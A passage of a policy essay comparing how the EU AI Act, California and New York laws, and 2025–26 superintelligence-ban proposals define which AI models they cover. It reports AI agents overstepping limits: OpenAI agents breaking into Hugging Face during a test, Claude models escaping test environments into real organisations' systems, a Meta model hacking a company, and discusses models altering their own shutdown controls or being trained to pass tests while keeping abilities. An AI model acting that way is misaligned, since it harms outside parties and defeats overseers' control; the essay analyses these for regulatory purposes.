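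Better algorithms have the same effect across the industry. Epoch AI's researchers estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in language modelling had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, a capability that takes 10²⁵ FLOP today would take about 4 × 10²³ in three years. Stanford University's 2025 AI Index reported that in 2022 the smallest model to score above 60 per cent on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, had 540 billion parameters. By 2024 Microsoft's Phi-3-mini could do it with 3.8 billion. One of the unnamed example models in the Commission's guidelines also has 3.8 billion parameters and was trained on 3.3 trillion tokens. Its training compute comes to 7.5 × 10²² FLOP, which is too little for the model to count as general-purpose under the Commission's rule of thumb.

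A developer can also train a small model on the output of a large one, which is called distillation. Under the guidelines, the small model's total includes the compute used to generate private training text but not the compute used to train the large model. Suppose a developer trains a 30-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens, including 1 trillion generated by a 500-billion-parameter model. Training takes 1.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and generating the text takes about 10²⁴, since each token needs only the two operations per parameter for prediction. The total is 2.8 × 10²⁴, well below the EU line, even if the larger model took 10²⁶ to train.

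The guidelines treat a company that modifies someone else's model as a new provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. In January 2025 DeepSeek fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba on about 800,000 examples, generated largely with its own reasoning model, R1. The result beat OpenAI's o1-mini on several maths and coding tests. Even at 10,000 tokens per example, the new text was less than a thousandth of the 18 trillion tokens in Alibaba's original training. The Commission calls the one-third rule indicative and mainly meant for the future, and the underlying test is whether the modification significantly changes the model. But the rule gives little warning of changes like DeepSeek's, which fell below the threshold by a factor of hundreds.

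Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever earns a reward, can also add a lot of ability for little compute. DeepSeek used it to turn V3 into a reasoning model, raising its score on a maths competition from 15.6 to 71 per cent. The computing cost about $200,000, compared with roughly $5.6 million for V3's main training. The EU count includes reinforcement learning, but it barely changed the total for DeepSeek's model. Other developers use much more compute for it, and xAI said it used about as much on reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as on the initial training.

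A threshold on training compute does not count the compute a model uses to answer questions. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7 per cent on a set of visual puzzles, and 87.5 per cent with 172 times as much compute for answering. Its training compute was the same in both cases, so users who can pay for the extra compute can get more out of a model than a regulator would expect from its training.

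Compute still has some value as a criterion, because the best model of any given year has usually been trained with a great deal of it. But a fixed threshold increasingly catches ordinary models too. When negotiators chose 10²⁵ in December 2023, the Commission thought it covered GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini. By June 2025, Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above it. In April 2026, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models were expected to pass it within months. Experts and EU governments had asked for a new number, he wrote, but the Commission had not committed to one.

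Raising the threshold would exempt the ordinary models but miss more of the efficient ones. If the threshold were instead set relative to the largest training run to date, the number of models it covered would change less over time. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), Kumar and Manning forecast that between 103 and 306 models would exceed 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, but that a rule covering models within a factor of ten of the largest run would catch only about 14 to 16 new ones a year. Such a rule is also closer to the Act's definition, which compares a model with the most advanced ones of its time. But a model could leave the class because a rival had trained a bigger one, even though the first model would be as dangerous as before.

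The Act addresses DeepSeek-V3 and its successors through the power to designate models below the compute threshold. According to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), an internal Commission note made a review of the threshold a priority for the year and postponed work on the criteria for systemic risk. That order seems backwards, since better criteria might catch the models that the threshold misses, which changing the threshold can't do.

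### The changes of 2026

In July 2026 the EU amended the Act with *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. It postponed the rules for the listed high-risk uses from August 2026 to December 2027, and the rules for high-risk AI inside regulated products to August 2028. The technical standards were late, and many countries had not set up the authorities to enforce the rules. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Raposo (2026) calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and thinks the EU has only bought itself time.

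At least one of the changes was substantive. AI that serves as a "safety component" of a product can count as high-risk, and legislators worried that the old definition covered too much. Under the new definition, a component has a safety function only if its maker intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Software that only makes a machine more convenient or efficient doesn't count unless its failure would endanger someone. Nevada had made the same kind of mistake with driverless cars, but the EU corrected its definition before the rules took effect.

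Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* notes that the duties for general-purpose models were not delayed. For now, the Act therefore places more obligations on companies for building a general-purpose model than for using one to reject job applicants, although other laws, such as those against discrimination, still apply to the rejections.

The Omnibus also added two prohibitions on harmful uses, which took effect on 2 December 2026. One covers realistic sexual images of identifiable people made without their consent, and the other covers child sexual abuse material. A ban on "nudification" apps alone would have been easy to evade, because a general image generator can produce the same pictures, so the prohibitions also cover general-purpose products. A provider breaks the law if it intends its system to make such material, or if the system can foreseeably and repeatedly do so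 and lacks reasonable safeguards. It can keep selling a general-purpose generator if it filters training data, blocks requests and responds when people get round the safeguards. Users break the law only if they set out to make the forbidden material.

The Commission has been able to fine model providers since 2 August 2026, and its AI Office sent its first formal requests for information later that month. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, the office asked some of the leading developers about safety and security, including outside testing. It sent another set of requests to more than 30 companies that had not published full summaries of their training data. Most large developers had already signed a voluntary code of practice, which gives them a recognised way to show that they comply. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act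 Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, notes that Meta had refused to sign and that X had accepted only the safety and security chapter.

### California and New York

American states began with compute too, but added other tests. The first big attempt was California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a paper from the Institute for Law and AI, compares two of its drafts. The first covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but to avoid missing efficient models, it also covered any that performed as well as a model trained with that much compute would have in 2024. The last covered only models that were trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million to train, so that it wouldn't cover cheap models as computing prices fell.

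California's next law, SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, follows the second pattern. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting the developer's later fine-tuning, but its main duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Those developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, which the law defines as risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Smaller developers whose models exceed the compute threshold mostly have to publish basic information about new models and report serious incidents.

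New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Besides the 10²⁶ threshold, the bill had tests based on training cost. It also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million, which addressed one of the gaps in how the EU counts compute. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after legislators agreed to bring it closer to California's law, with the same revenue test.

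| | EU AI Act, upper tier | SB 53 | RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute line | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| Other tests | Commission can add models below the line and release models above it | Revenue over $500 million for the main duties | Revenue over $500 million |
| Maximum fine | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
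| Start | August 2025; fines from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |

A company's revenue indicates whether it can afford to comply, but not how dangerous its model is. The revenue test spares universities and small firms, but a start-up with billions from investors and no revenue could also train a very large model and avoid most of the duties. The Commission can add a capable model that falls below the compute threshold, but neither state gives an official a similar power. California's technology department must review the definitions every year from 2027, but only the legislature can change them.

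The US has no comparable federal law. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and asked his advisers to draft a bill that would override many of them. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, and as of December 2026 Congress had not passed a law to pre-empt these two. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Democrats won both chambers in November, partly because voters were worried about AI and data centres. Their victory probably makes Congress less likely to pre-empt state laws without setting strong federal safety rules.

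### Should the law regulate uses or models?

Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) argue in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* that general-purpose models are poor targets for regulation. Older programs that screen tenants or score borrowers each do one job, and both help someone make a decision about a person. Both raise questions of fairness and explanation, so one set of rules can cover them. A general-purpose model can make those decisions too, but it can also write children's stories, draft contracts and fix software. Its risks include unsuitable content, invented legal citations and security holes. These uses share only the model's technical properties, such as its training compute, which are a poor guide to any of the harms. The paper concludes that rules for models are therefore "broad in scope, but shallow in substance".

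Some critics doubt that testing models before release would add much. Testers can evaluate a single-task system on the same kind of data it will process in practice, but a general-purpose model has no fixed task, and its behaviour can change a great deal when somebody fine-tunes it, writes a different prompt or builds it into a product.

Technical definitions encourage evasion, as they did in farming. EU law strictly controlled crops altered with recombinant DNA, so seed producers turned to chemicals and radiation, which cause random mutations and may be as risky or riskier. AI developers could likewise change their training methods to stay outside a definition.

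The argument is convincing for the Act's lower tier. A summary of training data may help a novelist find out whether a company used her books, but it doesn't help a job applicant whom a model has unfairly rejected. Their warning that a compute threshold could sweep in harmless climate models is weaker. The Commission's guidelines add a simple second test based on what a model can generate, which excludes a weather model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP because it doesn't generate language, or images or video from text.

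Wang and colleagues also allow exceptions. They accept technical proxies as a last resort if rules about uses are impractical, if the risk is severe, plausible and caused by the technology, and if the benefits outweigh the harms. They count catastrophic misuse and loss of control among the dangers for which waiting may mean acting too late. They suggest requiring image generators to block sexual images of real people, much as the EU has since done in effect. So they disagree with the Act's upper tier less than their main argument suggests.

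The best defence of a compute threshold is that it only has to select models for closer examination. *Legal Considerations* accepts that compute is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk, and that a rule based on a chain of proxies can easily stop serving its purpose. But compute is measurable, and developers can estimate it before training begins. If the threshold catches a model that poses little risk, the developer only has to submit a notification and perhaps run some unnecessary tests, so the threshold can be less precise than a ban would require. Someone must still examine the selected models, and there must be a way to add models that the threshold missed. The EU law provides for both, at least in its text.

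Some dangerous abilities come with general skill, so nobody can list them as uses in advance. Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models* compares a high-risk system to a supersonic aircraft and a powerful model to a jet engine that could go into many machines. Its example is Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which seems to be strong at cyberattack because it is very good at understanding and modifying software. Anthropic limited access to selected partners. A rule that covered only hacking tools might have missed Mythos, because Anthropic built it as a general-purpose model.

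Rules about uses are hardest to apply when a model does harm before anyone outside the laboratory has used it. In July 2026 OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI called the incident unprecedented, according to Soares. No customer had chosen a use for the agents. Laws against hacking apply only after a break-in has happened, and they were written for human intruders.

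The EU Act covers this kind of danger only partly. Its definition of general-purpose models excludes those used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. The guidelines count internal use as placing a model on the market if it is essential to a product or service for others, or if it affects the rights of people in the EU. Once a model is in the upper tier, its provider's duties extend back to the start of the main training run. But a company could argue that the Act does not cover a model it keeps purely for its own research. SB 53 covers the danger better because it requires large developers to assess the catastrophic risks of using their own models internally and to send summaries to the state.

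Regulators still depend heavily on what developers tell them. In November 2026 the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about their recent incidents, including how many had occurred and what the companies had changed. Uuk also describes an open letter in which campaigners, researchers and two members of the European Parliament ask for the EU to be able to check developers' claims about compute and test results itself.

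## Proposals to ban superintelligence as a class

The laws in Europe, California and New York let companies train ever more capable models as long as they assess and report the risks. Several proposals from 2025 and 2026 would instead forbid companies from building superintelligence, which nobody has built yet, until someone can control it. The proposals differ in the criteria they would use to identify what is forbidden.

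In the US, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493) on 23 September 2026. A few days later, Representative Ro Khanna described a planned bill against self-improving AI. In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced an Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, had already published a draft treaty in November 2025. In November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, proposed that AI companies agree on limits.

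| Class drawn by | Main proposal | What someone has to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | S. 5493 | The system exceeds people in most domains, or could disempower humanity |
| Precursor characteristic | S. 5493 | The system has any one of six listed traits |
| Activity | Khanna's bill | A model is improving itself or changing its own controls |
| Compute and research | MIRI's draft treaty | A training run is too large, or a research project is of a forbidden kind |
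| Measured ability | Altman and Brockman | The model predicts text better than an agreed limit allows |

### Better than people at most things

The sponsors of S. 5493 narrowed their definition of superintelligence within three weeks. Sanders and Casar's summary from early September, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", and systems that someone could easily modify to do so. Their later press release, reprinted by Orlando Advocate as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, defines superintelligence as AI that "exceeds human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains". Both versions also cover any system able to disempower humanity, for example by overthrowing the US government.

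The change from "match or exceed" to "exceeds" leaves room for AI that is as good as people but no better. A system that matches human ability across the board is usually called artificial general intelligence, or AGI. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that Sanders announced his bill on the day OpenAI released Astra, a model that Brockman said might be powerful enough to count as AGI. If Brockman was right, the first wording would have banned Astra.

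"Human" performance could mean that of an average adult, the best expert in each field, or everybody working together. A petition from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against superintelligence, describes AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". Max Tegmark, an MIT professor, told CBS News that a system smarter than all eight billion people together would certainly count as superintelligence (*Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says*). A model could beat the average adult at nearly everything years before it met either description.

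Whether a model exceeds people in "most domains" depends on how someone counts the domains. Suppose a model beats people at mathematics and programming but not at law, management or teaching, which is two domains out of five. If an expert witness divides mathematics and programming into three branches each, the model exceeds people in six domains out of nine and counts as a superintelligence. A company's expert would merge the branches again to avoid the ban. A company could also build a model that is superhuman at hacking and biology but mediocre at everything else, which would be dangerous without meeting the definition.

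A ban on systems that could disempower humanity would cover a sufficiently dangerous model, but nobody can test for that ability by letting a system try. Evaluators would have to test smaller skills, such as breaking into a dummy network, and judge whether together they would be enough to disempower humanity. A ban on development also requires this judgment before the model exists, when its developer can only predict its abilities.

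Resistbot's *Support the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a petition for the bill, credits the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy with the reply that laws often regulate categories whose boundaries take experts to interpret. That is true, and medicines are one example, but a drug company can ask the regulator before it sells anything, and if it guesses wrong about the answer, it is refused approval. Licensing therefore suits a vague definition much better than prosecution does. S. 5493 also has a licensing stage, and Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* explains that companies would need permission to develop advanced models and approval to deploy them. A new Department of Artificial Intelligence could order a dangerous system taken offline, altered or disabled.

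The UK bill is less likely to become law. Sobel introduced it as a private member's bill, and these rarely pass because Parliament gives them so little time. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* reports that ControlAI, a nonprofit that warns of extinction from superintelligence, drafted the bill to prevent the development of such systems "within the UK and beyond".

### Six traits, any one of them enough

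S. 5493 also bans systems that fall short of superintelligence but have a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", which the bill defines as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six, and nobody may develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that shows any one of them. Deployment includes use inside the company that made the system.

The first trait is the ability to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Another is the ability to get around restrictions to hack into computers. Casar has also said the bill would halt AI that can develop biochemical weapons.

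In November 2026, Del Schlangen objected in Reason, a libertarian magazine, that the sponsors' own description of today's models would bring those models under the ban. Their press release said that current AI can hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI", both of which are listed traits. He noted that one might dispute whether a model "greatly" accelerates research, but that "automate" has no such qualifier.

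Schlangen seems right about the wording, but whether the wording is a mistake depends on what one thinks of today's models. The sponsors want to stop advanced development now, and Sanders compares the situation to racing towards a cliff, where easing off the accelerator is not enough. They can point to several incidents from summer 2026. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* reports that, besides OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face, Anthropic disclosed three cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from outside testing environments and got into the real systems of three organisations. A Meta model hacked another company after a mistake in a test setup. If models like these are already part of the danger, a rule is not overinclusive just because it covers them.

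The sponsors describe a permanent ban on superintelligence and a temporary pause on advanced development, but the precursor rule blurs the distinction. A pause would stop new models and leave existing ones in use, while the rule's ban on possession would also cover a university that runs a capable model on its own computers. The sponsors say the new department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, so some models might be kept in altered form. But it would be hard to remove a model's ability to speed up AI research without making it worse at programming.

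Making any one trait sufficient increases the false catches and reduces the misses. Suppose that each trait has its own test, which wrongly flags a harmless system 5 per cent of the time and misses the trait half the time when it is there. Suppose also that a truly dangerous system has all six traits and that the tests err independently:

| Traits that trigger the ban | Harmless systems caught | Dangerous systems missed |
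|---|---|---|
| Any one of six | 26% | 2% |
| Any two | 3% | 11% |
| All six | almost none | 98% |

If one missed system could be catastrophic, the first row is the sensible choice even though it catches a quarter of the harmless systems. Real tests would not be independent, because a model that writes excellent software tends to be good at both hacking and AI research, so six tests would give less protection and fewer false alarms than the table suggests. Congress's assault weapons ban covered guns with two listed features, so gunmakers removed one, such as the bayonet mount. A developer cannot remove an ability as easily, but it can train a model to refuse certain work and pass the test, while the ability remains for anyone who later trains the refusal away. The September summary addressed this by including systems that somebody could "easily" modify, but the later press release does not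 repeat that phrase.

The penalties make the bill's breadth riskier. People who break the law recklessly, meaning that they knowingly take an unjustified risk, could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors liken to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies could be dissolved, which the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". But an engineer may not know whether a model "could lead to" superintelligence, whereas a person who has plutonium generally knows it. American judges read unclear criminal laws narrowly, as they did with the bump stock, so the harsh sentences could lead them to apply S. 5493 more narrowly than its sponsors intended.

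### Hernández's case for precise precursors

In *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)*, published a year before S. 5493, the lawyer Katalina Hernández (2025) criticised proposals to ban any AI that "could lead to human extinction". She argued that nobody can show a system belongs to that class until it has killed everyone, when it is too late to enforce the ban. She urged campaigners to define precise precursors instead, so that the law applies earlier, to the features that make extinction possible.

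Her second step concerns vague legal terms. Courts can handle ones such as "murder" because society survives a wrong verdict and because criminal penalties discourage people from coming close to breaking the law. She expected a ban on AGI to look more like the EU AI Act, with fines that companies could treat as a business expense. Their lawyers, like tax lawyers, would then find legal ways to achieve most of what the law was meant to prevent. She argued that a ban on AGI, unlike a tax code, would fail if companies avoided 80 per cent of it.

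She therefore wanted strict liability, which applies regardless of intent, and thresholds as definite as those in nuclear agreements. She cited the IAEA's quantities of fissile material and the missile export control threshold of a 500-kilogram payload and a 300-kilometre range. Purely as illustrations for AI, she gave the ability to copy itself without help, acquire resources on a large scale and deceive systematically.

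They also show how hard her task is. Inspectors can weigh plutonium, and a nuclear bomb requires fissile material. But there is no agreed unit for measuring deception, and an AI system might become dangerous without ever copying itself. S. 5493 is consistent with half of her advice, since it bans precursors before any harm occurs and makes violations punishable by prison, but its phrase "could lead to" is the sort of wording she warned against.

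One reader of Hernández's essay argued that lawmakers should start with a law that is too broad and narrow it as people learn where the danger lies, because companies that oppose a ban may grow stronger while lawmakers wait for a precise definition. Hernández agreed that nobody should wait for a perfect definition. But someone would have to narrow the ban later. Congress took seven years to make the fentanyl class permanent, and it left out a fast way to remove harmless substances.

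Another reader said that most serious proposals already use limits on compute or chips. The book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, suggests banning private ownership of more than eight top-end AI chips. Hernández conceded that she had overstated her case and that a limit on chips is at least workable, unlike a ban on "extinction-risk AI".

A third objection was that a slogan does not need to be as precise as a statute, since people campaigned against assault weapons without reciting the legal definition. She replied that the 1994 law did list models, features and magazine sizes, and that campaigners need an answer when a legislator asks what to put in a bill. Another reader countered that the law was precise, but much of what it listed had little to do with how many people a gun could kill.

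That reader wanted the US and China to publish a long list of forbidden activities and ban any new route to superintelligence as well, with a joint military strike as the penalty. This resembles the Chemical Weapons Convention, which combines lists of specific chemicals with a general ban. Hernández doubted that governments would stay so firm. People who had worked on the EU's voluntary code of practice for AI models had told her that drafts grew weaker after comments from the companies due to sign it.

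Her critics are right that a precise rule about the wrong feature is of little use, but this supports her request for more work on definitions. A catch-all clause works only if governments agree about the danger and are prepared to act on it, and at present they are not.

### Banning self-improvement

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) means that AI designs and builds better AI, which then does the same. It is an activity rather than a property of a finished model, so a ban could leave existing AI available to customers. In November 2026 Casar posted "Ban RSI" and told the podcast *Machine Gods* that a "skinny bill" on the subject might even attract Republicans. Asked how it would work, he pointed to S. 5493. According to *Reason*, that bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement" once and never defines it.

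Khanna's bill, the Human Control Over AI Act, would ban models that recursively improve themselves, or that change their own core objectives, containment or shutdown controls without human involvement, according to *Ro Khanna plans a bill to ban self-improving AI, CNBC reports* (Stan, 2026). The ban would last until federal safeguards exist and a new agency approves the activity. The agency would license the training and deployment of models, and independent auditors would work inside every leading laboratory and report to the agency.

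It is hard to define where recursive self-improvement begins. The day before Casar's post, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. Whether this counts as recursive self-improvement depends on whether the term includes a process in which people still run the company and choose its projects.

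Simple arithmetic shows how the pace could change. Suppose AI takes over a share *s* of the research work and does it instantly, while people do the rest at their old speed. Research then goes

1 / (1 − *s*)

times as fast. Anthropic has reported that AI led 26 per cent of its research and development in August 2026, up from 1 per cent in March, according to Exame's *Ritmo de evolução da IA pode se tornar incontrolável nos próximos anos* (2026). By the formula, that alone would make research at most 1.35 times as fast. METR measured the progress of models rather than the speed of research, and AI also helps with work that people lead, so its figure can be higher. A share of 50 per cent gives a doubling, 80 per cent a factor of five, and 90 per cent a factor of ten. Most of the acceleration comes late, and a rule that waited for a tenfold speed-up would leave little time to react after a fivefold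 one.

Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* paraphrases Casar as describing self-improvement as AI building more advanced versions of itself "without human input". A company could avoid a statute that used this test by having an employee approve each step, even if the employee understood little of what he was approving. A statute that covered any AI help with AI research would apply to a programmer whose software completes a line of code. It would also apply to AI that looks for faults in other AI, which safety researchers want more of.

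In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz distinguishes AI that can fully automate AI research from AI that can do every task on a computer, and complains that people who argue about timing often mean different milestones. A legislature banning superintelligence would have to pick a milestone. It could also cap the share of research that AI may lead, but companies would then have a reason to overstate their employees' share.

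In September 2026, 22 researchers, including OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's cofounder Jack Clark, published a paper on the subject through the University of Cambridge. They estimated that progress could be ten times as fast in about a year and a half if nothing slows the process. They recommended mandatory reports on how much research AI does, and independent auditors inside some companies, as American banking and nuclear regulators have. The reports would at least give legislators figures on which to base a definition.

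The part of Khanna's bill about a model's own controls is easier to apply. Logs can record that a model altered its shutdown mechanism, and no honest project needs a model to do that without permission. The bill would also make it a crime for employees to disable logging, containment or kill switches, and employees would usually know they were doing so. But the new agency would focus on four companies, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. Unless its rules reach further, a fifth company would be the obvious place to do the banned work.

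### Limits on compute and research

MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, limits training compute instead of trying to recognise superintelligence. It would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP, and any further training of an existing model above 10²³ FLOP. Developers would have to report runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP before starting them. Grok 4 took about 500 times the 10²⁴ limit to train, and even DeepSeek-V3, which used relatively little compute, took three times the limit. People could keep using today's models, but nobody could train another on that scale.

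Treaty members would move every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips into facilities that inspectors monitor. This threshold makes sense given the limits. At 40 per cent of their rated speed, 16 H100s perform about 6.3 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, so they would need 18 days to reach 10²² FLOP and five years to reach 10²⁴. A thousand hidden H100s could reach 10²⁴ in 29 days. Inspectors could therefore overlook many small clusters without much risk, as long as they found the large ones and nobody linked the small ones together.

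They could also do so only while training methods stood still. Better algorithms steadily weaken any fixed limit on compute. One of Hernández's readers gave the example of university researchers who, about four months after OpenAI announced its first reasoning model, could add similar abilities to an existing model for under $5,000. He wrote that counting chips will not prevent superintelligence if it turns out to need an idea of that kind rather than a bigger computer.

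The treaty would also restrict research, to keep its compute limits from going out of date. It would forbid work on making advanced models more capable or efficient, on training across scattered or consumer-grade computers, on new approaches to AI beyond machine learning, and on faster AI chips. Without the research ban, the limits would have to fall every year or two.

The restriction on algorithm research is the most overinclusive part of the plan. A method that halves the cost of training a model to read X-rays would probably halve the cost of training a dangerous one. The restriction is also harder to verify, because a researcher can work out an algorithm on paper and test it on a few chips. Inspectors would have to rely on interviews, whistleblowers, auditors inside companies and spying, which are better at finding an organisation of several hundred people than a group of three. The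 draft treaty is a detailed version of Joy's request in 2000 for limits on "certain kinds of knowledge", and it has the same weakness.

The treaty would depend on a coalition led by the United States and China. Members could impose export controls and sanctions on countries that stayed out, and as a last resort use sabotage or force to stop a dangerous project. MIRI's researchers concede that the political will for such a treaty does not exist yet, and that progress in AI could make the treaty less effective.

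### Limits on perplexity

Altman and Brockman's proposal, which The Next Web reported on 30 November 2026, would let companies continue developing AI in stages. The companies would agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and each company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each limit. Pachocki suggested the proposal's metric, perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text.

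A language model gives a probability to every token that could come next. To measure perplexity, an evaluator runs the model over text it has not seen and records the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ that it gave to the *n* tokens that really did come next. Then

perplexity = exp(−(ln *p*₁ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*).

If a model always gives the right token a probability of one quarter, its perplexity is 4, the same as if it were guessing among four equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity is better, so a limit on ability would set a minimum perplexity.

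Unlike a limit on training compute, a limit on perplexity still works when a developer finds a more efficient way to train, because the model's perplexity falls even though its compute does not rise. Anyone with access to the model and some fresh text can measure its perplexity in a few hours.

Jared Kaplan, a cofounder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, that companies could easily game it, and that a limit would push them towards more reinforcement learning.

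All three objections look sound. Reinforcement learning can greatly improve a model's reasoning without making it better at predicting ordinary text, so a company that had reached the limit could keep improving its model this way. The class would exclude a model that is very good at hacking but predicts text poorly, and include one that predicts gossip and poetry extremely well but can do little else.

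One easy way to game perplexity is to split the text into more tokens. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with log probabilities that add up to −500. If the first model splits the passage into 250 tokens, its perplexity is exp(2), or 7.4. If the second splits it into 200, its perplexity is exp(2.5), or 12.2, and it looks much weaker. Evaluators can correct for this by dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens. It is harder to stop a company from submitting an early version of a model and using a later one. An outsider would have to hold the test passages and confirm that the model being tested is the one in use.

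The Cambridge paper, which Pachocki also signed, suggested limiting how far models may advance in a given period. Perplexity could be one of several measures of that advance. It would work less well as the legal boundary of a ban, because the ban would then depend on a single number.

### Secret training and stolen copies

None of the five methods works if a company can build a forbidden system without anyone noticing. A very large training run is difficult to hide because it needs thousands of chips and a lot of electricity, and hundreds of people know about it. A finished model is much easier to hide because it is a computer file, and whoever steals it can run it on far fewer chips than its training required. S. 5493 would have the new department supervise the destruction of any superintelligence, but officials could never be sure they had found every copy.

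Inspectors would also struggle to understand what they saw. InfoCom's *Ερευνητές προειδοποιούν ότι η πρόοδος στην AI μπορεί να ξεπεράσει την ανθρώπινη* (2026) reports that the outside researchers who examined the Hugging Face break-in said they had to use AI to analyse it because the operation was so large. Dawn Song, a vice-president for AI research at Meta who also co-wrote the Cambridge paper, thinks people already need AI to monitor AI agents. A regulator that relied on AI in this way would depend on systems much like the ones it was policing, and a precursor rule would need to exempt the regulator's systems.

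Employees may be the best source of information about secret projects. Several people at the leading companies have endorsed S. 5493 by name. The Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, as saying that superintelligence could go extremely well or extremely badly and that "we shouldn't be playing such games". People with such views are more likely to report a secret project than the staff of a Soviet weapons factory were, at least in countries where reporting it is safe.

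### Other countries and President Trump

American law would not stop a Chinese company from building superintelligence. S. 5493 would make it US policy to seek international agreements and use export controls to prevent superintelligence everywhere, and Khanna's bill would do much the same. Export controls have kept China short of chips, but a country short of chips can still train a few large models.

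Whether a ban by one country makes sense depends partly on who else might build the technology. Let *a* be the chance of catastrophe if American companies carry on, *b* the chance of catastrophe if a rival builds superintelligence instead, and *p* the probability that a rival does so despite the ban. The ban reduces the danger if *pb* is less than *a*, which means that

*p* < *a* / *b*.

If a rival's superintelligence would be three times as dangerous as one's own, a ban helps only if the rival has less than a one-in-three chance of building it. If the two would be equally dangerous, a ban helps as long as the rival might fail. People who fear Chinese dominance tend to think a Chinese superintelligence would be much more dangerous than their own. Supporters of a ban mostly think that nobody can control superintelligence, so the two would be about equally dangerous. This comparison leaves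 out the benefits of AI and the value of delay, but the two sides could agree about China's chances and still disagree about the ban because they differ on the relative danger.

President Trump opposes both a domestic and an international ban. He told the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2026 that "We will only encourage superintelligence", and that the United States would reject any globalist scheme to control AI. Common Dreams judged from his remarks that he did not know "superintelligence" had a special meaning, since he also ordered officials to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" because "artificial" sounds fake. His policy is still clear enough, as ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* notes that his June executive order only invites developers to share models with the government before release.

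S. 5493 was still in committee in November. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both chambers, but Trump could veto the bill, and overriding him would take a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

### What a ban would cost

Trump objects mainly on economic grounds, saying he would not "stifle growth of something that will be bigger than the Industrial Revolution". If he is right about the size of the benefits, even a short pause would delay many medicines, inventions and pay rises. Schlangen also argues that a ban would harm liberty by punishing people for what a system could do rather than for any harm it has done, and he mocks the idea that saving humanity requires another Cabinet department.

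The Cambridge paper, which favours more regulation, warns that badly drafted rules could let a government slow every company except its favourite. A department that can decide which models "could lead to" superintelligence would have that power, and the president could dismiss its head at will. A limit in FLOP or a published test leaves officials less room for favouritism, which is a reason to prefer even a crude number to a broadly worded standard.

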